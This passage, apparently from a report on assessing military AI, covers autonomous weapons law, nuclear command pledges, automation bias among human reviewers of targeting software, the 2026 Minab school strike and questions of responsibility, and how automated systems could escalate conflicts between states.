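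Critics of the argument can reply that ordinary weapons also kill people whom nobody has looked at. An artillery crew may fire at a map reference without seeing who is there. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than the shells it replaced, banning it would protect one idea of dignity but lead to more civilian deaths. Opponents of the weapons could answer that the gunners chose that place for a reason, while nobody chose the person the machine found. This difference is real, but it is smaller when a commander has confined the weapon to one trench for five minutes. It is also hard to explain why the difference should outweigh saving many civilian lives, if anyone could show that the weapon would do so.

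The legal argument often relies on the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Where treaties do not cover a case, the clause keeps civilians and fighters protected by custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The December draft repeated the clause. Pakistan's delegate cited it in September as a reason to look beyond the rules on targeting.

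Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guides how they interpret other rules. Governments that consider existing law sufficient can also argue that treaties already cover autonomous weapons, so the clause does not apply. It is also unclear how a court would establish what the public conscience demands. The clause is therefore an uncertain basis for telling a commander that a weapon is already illegal, but a better reason for a government to agree to a new ban.

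The dignity objection has little force against a gun that shoots down missiles or a drone that destroys an empty launcher. An assessor should raise it when a weapon targets people, but should not present it as a complaint about inadequate testing, because a supplier may then spend years improving the weapon without answering the objection.

### Nuclear weapons

At least four of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Britain, France and China) have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The possible harm is so great that even a very low error rate would be hard to accept, and few governments see much military benefit in letting a machine decide.

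The pledges on nuclear use differ in what they cover. In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision itself. That narrower wording does not clearly rule out using a language model to summarise the warning data that a president reads before deciding.

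When a person exercises control also matters. Suppose a government builds a system that launches missiles automatically if an attack destroys its leadership, and a general switches it on during a crisis. Nobody could check whether the attack was real before the missiles left, yet someone who counts switching the system on as human control could say that a human made the decision. A useful pledge would therefore require a person to authorise each launch when it happens, and would also cover the warnings and assessments that person relies on.

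## Checking that the human can exercise that control

A rule that a person must approve every strike protects nobody unless that person has enough time to decide, sees more than a label, knows how the software tends to fail, and has the authority to refuse safely. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. For example, an analyst who has all day to study an undated photograph of a launcher still can't tell whether the launcher has left.

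### How many minutes each target gets

Time is the easiest of the four to check. The assessor multiplies the number of reviewers on duty by the minutes in the day, then divides by the number of targets they have to review.

A hypothetical headquarters with 20 reviewers on duty around the clock has 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes of review time a day. That allows 28.8 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day, roughly the pace of the first day against Iran, and less than three minutes per target at 10,000.

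These are upper limits, because reviewers also eat, attend briefings and write reports. The count should include every target they review, not only those struck. If they reject half, 1,000 strikes require 2,000 reviews, and the time per review falls to 14.4 minutes. Work also arrives in bursts. If 500 of the day's 1,000 targets come in within three hours, each of those 500 gets 7.2 minutes, although the daily average has not changed.

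A commander can also use the calculation to limit the number of targets per day. If a proper check takes 15 minutes on average, 20 reviewers can check at most 1,920 targets a day. The law sets no minimum time for a check, and a launcher in an empty quarry may need far less time than a house in a town.

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Reviewers may not check a machine's advice even when they have enough time. Automation bias can lead them to act on wrong advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable.

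Routine can encourage automation bias. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that kept halting with poorly explained error messages. Its operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator pressed it several times and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

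In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether partly hidden aircraft were friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After answering, participants usually received advice that was said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that was right or wrong at random. They then changed their answers about 23 per cent of the time.

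People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least AI background, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include sensible switches, so they measure reliance rather than error.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide. When the AI's advice in these rounds was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser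 was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing.

Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years after the civilians. They were also volunteers, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same share as civilians. This figure probably overstates the cadets' distrust. It covers 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer, and to count keeping that answer as rejecting the advice.

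People deferred far more in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked as showing either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

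| Experiment | Participants | Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after the robot disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 135 | 58% | 72% | 54% |
| Second | 423 | 67% | 65% | 41% |

The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues did not try to imitate real targeting. Much of the gap may also come from the tasks themselves, since the cadets had a guide to check against and the people facing the robot had only a brief memory. A reviewer who can watch the original drone video is more like the cadets, while one who sees only a target's name and score has even less information than the robot's partners.

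Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations and reviewers catch 80 per cent of them, so ten get through. If an improved model makes only ten errors but reviewers trust it more and catch only 20 per cent, eight still get through.

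### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system had correct data on the airliner, which was climbing in a civilian air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the crew misread the data and concluded that a fighter was descending to attack. The Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain.

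The crew had not trusted the machine too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Navy trained Aegis crews to put human decisions ahead of the system's. The captain had the authority to hold fire, but he was acting on wrong information under severe stress.

The Army used its Patriot air-defence system in the opposite way. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This training suited heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even a system that very rarely misidentified aircraft was likely to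 shoot down a friendly one eventually.

Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who studied both incidents afterwards, recounts them in *Patriot Wars*. In the first, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any shot.

That safeguard failed in the second incident. Radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile found no enemy missile and hit a US Navy F-18 instead. The officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would cause a launch in automatic mode.

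Hawley says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". An Army general described the crew's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley doubts that people can stay alert through such long, uneventful shifts.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how the Pentagon and its contractors developed the software for both Patriot and the *Vincennes*. This explanation is compatible with operator error, because a confusing display or an all-or-nothing automatic mode makes mistakes more likely. An assessor should therefore test reviewers on the actual screens they will use.

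### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* published the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the accounts, reports that the officers put Lavender's accuracy at 90 per cent. By the officers' account, reviewers mostly just confirmed that the target was a man. One source described being a "rubber stamp" and spending about 20 seconds on each target, according to The Washington Times (2024).

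The Israeli military denied using AI to create kill lists (SiliconANGLE, *IDF denies it uses AI software to target individuals in Gaza*, 2024) and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions (The Conversation, *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*). Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think the claim that reviewers had only seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that commanders chose to accept.

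Six insiders' accounts are serious evidence, but readers cannot question unnamed sources or tell how typical their experience was. A rule requiring independent examination also doesn't prove that analysts followed it. Review logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long each analyst spent on each review and which files they opened.

If the officers' description is right, giving analysts more time would not by itself have helped much. Suppose Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the 37,000 people, or 3,700. A check that each target was male would clear only the women among those 3,700, whether it took 20 seconds or 20 minutes. If commanders set a low threshold, however, analysts who applied it were following policy rather than showing automation bias, and retraining them would not fix the problem.

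### What an assessor should measure

A headquarters can collect most of the evidence from its own software, if the software records what reviewers open, approve and reject.

| Measure | Sign of failure | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations rejected | Close to zero | The software makes very few errors |
| Planted errors caught | Reviewers approve many, especially late in a shift | The planted errors are much harder to spot than real ones |
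| Time spent on each review | Times shrink as the workload grows | The extra targets are simpler |
| Source data opened, and its age | Reviewers open only the summary, or the screen shows no date | The summary includes the original picture and its date |
| What follows a refusal | Superiors routinely approve the target anyway | The superiors have newer evidence |

The rejection rate alone can mislead. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and two teams each reject 50, a rate of 5 per cent. The first team rejects all 50 wrong recommendations. The second rejects 50 at random to look diligent, so it catches two or three errors and lets the other 47 or 48 through.

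An assessor can tell the two teams apart by slipping some recommendations known to be wrong, and others known to be right, into ordinary work and counting how many of each the reviewers accept. Kahn and colleagues sorted their results the same way, by whether the advice was right and whether people followed it. A team that rejects nearly everything would catch the planted errors but also reject most of the correct recommendations.

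Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't expect them, and the software must make it impossible for one to reach a weapon. If nobody can guarantee that, the test should be run in an exercise. The number of planted errors also matters, because a team that catches all 30 could still be missing up to about 10 per cent of such errors, by the rule of thumb for trials with no failures.

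The errors should vary. One might be a timber lorry labelled as a launcher, another a location that is two days old, and a third a proposal to strike a hospital, since the language models in Drinkall's simulations chose targets openly labelled as civilian. The assessor should also remove something, such as a school from the map, to see whether reviewers notice omissions, which the cadet experiment did not test. Unfamiliar errors are especially useful, because Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

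Reviewers need the original pictures, messages or radar tracks to catch such errors. They also need the date of each, because a building may have changed use since someone photographed it. According to Common Dreams, the officers in the *+972* report said that nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind Lavender's choices.

An assessor needs more than software logs to judge reviewers' competence and authority. To check competence, the assessor can ask reviewers what each command does in each operating mode, which the officer in the second Patriot incident may not have known. CSET recommends qualification standards for users and requalification where needed. Requalification would make sense whenever a supplier replaces a model. To check authority, the assessor can follow refused targets through the records and compare how much work it takes to refuse and to approve. If approval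 takes one click but refusal takes a written report and a call to a colonel, tired reviewers will refuse less often.

Interviews can add to these measures but can't replace them. After the *Vincennes* incident, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first said that the airliner had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation found the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor.

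If reviewers miss too many planted errors, the commander can reduce the number of targets, add staff or give reviewers better access to the source data. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Deliberation may help, but writing down an answer first is not enough, because their participants did that and still deferred to the robot. Recording that first answer would at least let an assessor see how often the software changes a reviewer's mind.

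### Human error and the time that software saves

Supporters of decision-support software can point out that people also make mistakes without it, and that it can free up time for difficult cases. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that AI's value lies in making messy data usable and building better tools for human decision makers, but warns that this help also encourages people to hand over their judgement.

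Suppose software lets the 20 reviewers settle 900 of the day's 1,000 targets in ten minutes each. That takes 9,000 of their 28,800 minutes and leaves more than three hours for each of the 100 hard cases. But if the commander responds by raising the total to 2,880 targets, spending ten minutes on each takes the whole day, and the hard cases get no extra time. The software must also sort the cases correctly, so some of the planted errors should be in cases it labels easy.

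People working with software do not always do better than people alone. Holbrook's participants were less accurate after the robot disagreed with them than they were on their own. The robot's advice was random, however, and a good system might well have improved their results.

Close human review is sometimes impractical, as with the ship's missile-defence gun. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. An army that expects such attacks should not count an operator's approval as a safeguard. Similarly, if reviewers at a headquarters keep approving planted errors, an assessor should judge the headquarters' targeting software as though no one were checking its recommendations.

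## Investigating a strike that went wrong and fixing responsibility

Human approval did not prevent one of the worst errors of the Iran campaign. On the first day, 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during school hours. Critics soon suspected AI, and Claude in particular. Later reporting attributes the error mainly to a database entry about ten years out of date.

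### What happened in Minab

The best-documented death toll from the Minab school strike is 156. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the local prosecutor's final count: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Many reports called it a girls' school, but 73 of the dead pupils were boys. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Early figures were higher, with Iranian state media reporting at least 175.

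The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile diving into the compound, and ProPublica notes that no other party to the war is known to have Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran. Shalev reports that in May Admiral Cooper conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By June Trump was saying that nobody had done it on purpose.

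A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council examined satellite images, videos and munitions and concluded that the school building "was the intended point of impact", according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. If the mission is right, the missiles hit where they were aimed, and the error happened earlier in the targeting cycle.

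The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* found from satellite images that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's target database still listed it as part of the base.

An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not connect to the main database, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That headline overstates the findings, in which AI is one of several causes.

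The Pentagon has not published its own account. Lawmakers say an officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April and the command has held it since (Egypt Independent, 2026). Bloomberg reported in October that the nearly finished report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and overreliance on AI, and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted it withheld until after the November elections. The report was still unreleased on 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Everything known about its findings therefore comes from unnamed officials, who may have described them selectively.

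### What generated the target

The case against Claude rests on two reports of its use in the wider campaign, neither of which connects it to the school. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Central Command used the model for "target identification", among other tasks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

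There is better evidence that the school came from an old list. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on one, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar account from former military officials. In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, the legal scholar Bo (2026) also judged Claude unlikely to be the main cause. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was among them.

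Even if people put the school on a list years ago, Maven may have moved it from that list to the targets for the first day's strikes. An investigator would need the entry's history to tell whether it did.

| What the history might show | What it would mean for the argument against commercial AI |
|---|---|
| Analysts listed the building years ago, and planners took it straight from that list | It would say nothing about any model's accuracy |
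| Maven proposed the building or ranked it highly because of the old entry | It would count against targeting software that does not check the age of its data, but not against language models |
| Claude summarised the file and left out evidence of a school | It would be direct evidence that the model was not ready for this task |
| Claude proposed the building as a target | It would be stronger evidence still, and would contradict Defense One's account of Claude's role |

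The public evidence fits the first two rows best. It does not rule out the third, because nobody has published what, if anything, Claude was asked about Minab.

### Who checked it, and what they saw

The Washington Post reports that a three-star commander usually approves such a target after lawyers have reviewed it, but the paper could not find out who approved this one. Reviewers would also normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti writes that they would have had little reason to doubt the military label unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. Bo points out that recent pictures clearly showed painted walls, play areas and sports fields. Both can be right if reviewers saw the label and never opened a recent picture. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received an updated check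 at all.

Accounts also differ on what the planners thought they were attacking. One of the Post's sources said the building was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the area. The UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The difference matters to an investigator because a commander, unlike a factory, can leave within the hour. A strike on one would have required very recent information, and whoever gathered it should have been in a good position to notice a school.

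Few specialists were available to catch the error. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. This goes beyond ordinary automation bias, because they relied on a check the software may never have been built to make. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It later added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Such a check was evidently feasible by then, though it might still have missed the school.

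The strike weakens the official assurance that a human decision is enough protection. Human approval may still have prevented other mistakes, but nobody has published how many schools and clinics reviewers removed from the lists. A random check of 100 of the first day's 1,000 targets would have had only a 10 per cent chance of including the school. To be sure of checking it, staff would have needed to compare old and new pictures of every building on the list.

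Supporters of AI can fairly say that software is well suited to that work. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, and that an internet search could have prevented it. Even Iranian business listings included the school. A model that only looks for reasons not to strike is also safer than one that proposes targets, because its false alarms cause delays rather than deaths. The Pentagon could use the original files to test whether the models available in February would have found the school. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for tools of this kind and so do not get them.

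### Which records would settle the dispute

An investigator would want the edit history of the database entry, the images reviewers opened and their dates, Maven's log of rankings, and the name of each person who approved the target. If Claude handled the file, the investigator would also need the request, the documents supplied with it, its answer and the exact model version. The public does not know how much of this evidence survives.

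Investigators can learn from logs what a model received and returned, but usually not why it gave that answer. Bo warns that this opacity could seriously hamper efforts to hold anyone accountable. Investigators can partly get around it by repeating the request. If they gave Claude the same file 100 times and it never left out the evidence of a school, its true rate of omission would probably be below 3 per cent, by the rule of thumb for trials with no failures, and the cause would more likely lie elsewhere. If it left the evidence out 30 times, the Pentagon had been relying on a model that often failed at this task. The test requires the old version of Claude, and the Pentagon has since moved Maven to other models.

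States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. The Geneva Conventions, which bind the United States, require states to search for people who may have committed the gravest breaches and bring them to trial. Geneva Centre's *Urgent Debate on the Protection of Children and Education Institutions* (2026) called for a prompt, thorough and impartial inquiry into Minab. An investigation may reasonably take months when much of the evidence is secret, but leaving the report with the command that carried out the strike is harder to defend. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed its intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

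### When a mistake becomes a war crime

An attack can break the law of war without being a war crime. A state breaks the law if its forces fail to take feasible precautions, such as checking a recent picture. To convict a person, a court also has to establish what that person knew and intended.

Three imaginary officers show the difference between a mistake, recklessness and intent. The first sees a file labelled "naval facility", with no sign that it is old, and approves the strike. This officer has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one. The second notices that the pictures are ten years old, hears from a colleague that there may now be a school on the site, and approves the strike anyway to keep to the schedule. This officer is reckless, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. The third knows that the building is a school full of children and orders the attack for that reason,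 which is plainly a war crime.

Courts disagree about the second officer. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, a stricter test. That court is unlikely to hear the Minab case because neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran would have to accept its jurisdiction, or the UN Security Council would have to refer the case.

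The UN mission used the broader test. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and said the country had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Independent lawyers also had doubts. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejected the mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

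Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence that someone knowingly accepted the risk. She thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to argue otherwise. The 2019 note complicates this, because although someone in the US government had recorded the changes at the site, the people who approved the strike may never have seen the note. A state can be at fault because its offices did not share what they knew, but a prosecutor cannot prove one person's guilt by combining what several people knew.

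### What the state, commander, operator and supplier answer for

The state's liability is the simplest to establish. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and customary law, a state that breaks the law of war owes compensation and is responsible for everything its armed forces do. Nobody has to prove that a particular officer meant harm, and the state cannot excuse itself by blaming software its forces chose to use. It has a defence if its forces took every feasible precaution and still made an honest mistake. That defence looks weak for the Minab strike, because recent pictures would have revealed the school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly argued that the strike could not be reduced to a "blameless mistake".

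Foreign victims rarely win compensation by suing the US government over wartime attacks. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died, without admitting legal liability.

Commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. They can also be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of those crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. This second rule is hard to apply to software, which is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would have to show that someone further down the chain of command committed a crime, or that the commander used the software knowing it would probably cause an unlawful attack. US military law also punishes neglect of duty, so an officer who skipped a required check could be charged even if the strike was not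 a war crime.

The operator often knows the least about the target. A sailor who launches a Tomahawk at coordinates supplied by headquarters normally has no means of checking what is there and may rely on those who do. That changes if the sailor can see that something is wrong, for example when a live picture shows children in a playground.

Suppliers are the hardest to hold responsible. Someone who helps commit a war crime is generally guilty only if they knew about the crime, and a company whose model misreads a file has no such knowledge. Victims could try to sue for negligence, but US courts often protect military contractors. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded a manufacturer whose equipment followed reasonably precise government specifications, provided it had warned the government of dangers it knew about. This defence may fit a commercial model less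 well, since the company designed it for many customers and not to Pentagon specifications. A supplier that hid a known fault would be in the weakest position. Palantir's answer about the data would matter in such a case, because a court would ask whether anyone had hired the company to check the data.

### The responsibility gap

Some critics, including the philosopher Robert Sparrow in 2007, have argued that autonomous weapons would cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Suppose the launcher drone passes its tests and then destroys a lorry with a family inside. Its engineers did not intend this and could not have predicted it. The commander relied on good test results, no operator was watching, and punishing the drone would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

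The usual reply is that whoever fields the weapon is responsible for it, because the commander chose to send the drone knowing that it might make mistakes, and the state chose to buy it. This works well for compensation and discipline, which do not depend on proving intent, but less well for criminal guilt, because it would be unfair to convict a commander of a war crime for an error that no one could have foreseen.

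Human error leaves the same gap in responsibility, which critics sometimes overlook. In 2015 a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but found no war crime, because the personnel had not known they were firing on a hospital. Since the objection about responsibility applies equally to Kunduz, it cannot justify banning only machines. The objection is stronger if machines make such deaths more common, or make it easier for everyone involved to blame someone else.

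Testing can narrow the gap. In the earlier example, the second version of the drone's model mistook 6 per cent of lorries for launchers in snow. If a commander who had read that result sent the drone over a snowy road with 50 civilian lorries, and it could attack any lorry it misidentified, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. The commander could hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. But if nobody had tested the drone in snow, the commander could plead ignorance, which gives armies a legal incentive not to test. Armed forces can remove this incentive by making it an offence to field a model without the required tests. Using a commercial model prematurely would then be a fault in itself, whether or not anyone could have foreseen the particular error.

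An army also needs to decide in advance who is responsible for each task, including keeping the target data current. The US database already assigns every target to an agency that has to update it. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school in Minab was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency.

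## Assessing how automation changes escalation between states

Investigators can take months to establish why a missile hit the wrong building, but the government whose territory it hit may have only hours to decide how to respond. The missiles that struck the school in Minab were part of a campaign that had already begun, but the same mistake during a tense peace might have started a war.

### How a crisis grows between human crews

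Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait. A patrol boat from one passes close to a frigate from the other, and the frigate's captain switches on its missile-guidance radar. The boat's captain takes this as preparation for an attack and fires a warning shot. By evening both governments have sent more ships, although neither wanted a fight.

Cold War strategists compared escalation to climbing a ladder. Lin-Greenberg (2022) explains in *Wargame of Drones* that a state can climb by using more force or by spreading the fight to new places, and that its rival reacts to the threshold it believes the state has crossed. The boat's captain saw the radar as a large step, although the frigate's captain considered it a small one.

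People can also choose not to escalate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American reconnaissance plane without permission from Moscow. President Kennedy said the United States should bomb the air-defence sites if they fired on more planes, but he did not order an attack that day. He had time to consider whether Soviet leaders had intended the attack, and a way to send them a message. The next day, the Soviet leader agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba.

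Strategists call a crisis stable if neither side feels pressure to attack first. Horowitz adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that war can still break out in a stable crisis, but only if at least one side deliberately chooses it.

### Less time to decide

In 1983 Soviet warning satellites reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) point out that people could double-check such alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. An armed drone boat that fires two seconds after detecting a threat leaves people no time to check.

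Horowitz wrote about speed in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*, and explains in his 2026 paper how the danger could spread to nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may authorise local commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, or plan to launch as soon as a warning arrives. According to *Risky Business*, an article from the nuclear-security organisation NTI, Horowitz has also warned that fighting at machine speed can hasten defeat as well as victory.

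A ship's missile-defence gun also reacts in seconds, but Altmann and Sauer say such older defences repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, from a fixed site or a ship. The Patriot shootdowns show these defences can still kill the wrong people. An armed drone boat can also cross the strait and attack a crewed ship.

Software that only advises can give leaders more time. Suppose a missile will arrive in 12 minutes. If staff need six minutes to confirm the launch, the president has six to decide. If software confirms it in two, the president has ten. The gain disappears if the armed forces use the extra four minutes to launch sooner. It also shrinks if the president uses them to choose from a machine-made list that omits the best option. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises this last danger.

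### Systems that set each other off

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same out-of-print biology textbook. One program set its price slightly below the other seller's, and the other set its price about 27 per cent above the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the price by about 1.27, so a book that started at $100 would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. Altmann and Sauer report that the actual price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers intervened.

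Weapons could follow the same arithmetic. If each side's software fires two shots for every one it detects, an exchange that starts with one shot reaches 512 shots in the tenth volley. If each side's software fires one shot for every two it detects, an exchange that starts with eight shots falls to one in the fourth. A navy can test its own rule in advance, but not how that rule will interact with the rival's secret software.

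Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with one another. If two swarms face each other at close range, the software on one side may mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and attack before it loses its own drones. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario without such an error. Leaders try to look tough in negotiations by programming stricter defence policies into their drone fleets, until one border violation triggers a response that violates the next border. Although hypothetical, this scenario is a reason to examine the orders people give the machines as well as the machines' reliability.

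The best-known analogy is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped drive down US share prices. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and regained most of the loss within the hour. A circuit breaker, which automatically suspends trading, helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

The analogy with automated trading understates the danger, because a stock exchange can halt trading and cancel trades, while no authority can halt two navies at once or undo a sinking. But it overstates the speed. A trader can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a drone boat has to come within range and soon runs out of missiles. Runaway fighting at sea might therefore last minutes or hours, long enough for an operator with a working radio link to stop it.

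Two missile-defence guns would not normally start an automatic exchange of fire, because each fires only at objects approaching the ship it protects. Altmann and Sauer note, however, that some automatic systems already fire back at the source of an attack, and two of those could start one. Two headquarters that use decision-support software can also provoke each other, but a person has to approve each step and can refuse.

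### Signals of restraint that machines miss

A frigate captain who wants to calm a crisis might turn the ship's guns away or withdraw a few miles. Another captain would probably understand the gesture, but software trained to detect attacks may register only a change of course.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the US think tank RAND reported on a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. It concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, especially signals of de-escalation. RAND described its report as exploratory and recommended more games. A single game can show how a crisis could go wrong, but not how often that would happen.

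The players also set their weapons to different levels of autonomy to show resolve. A real rival could easily miss this signal because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. A crew is easier to see, and RAND suggested that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

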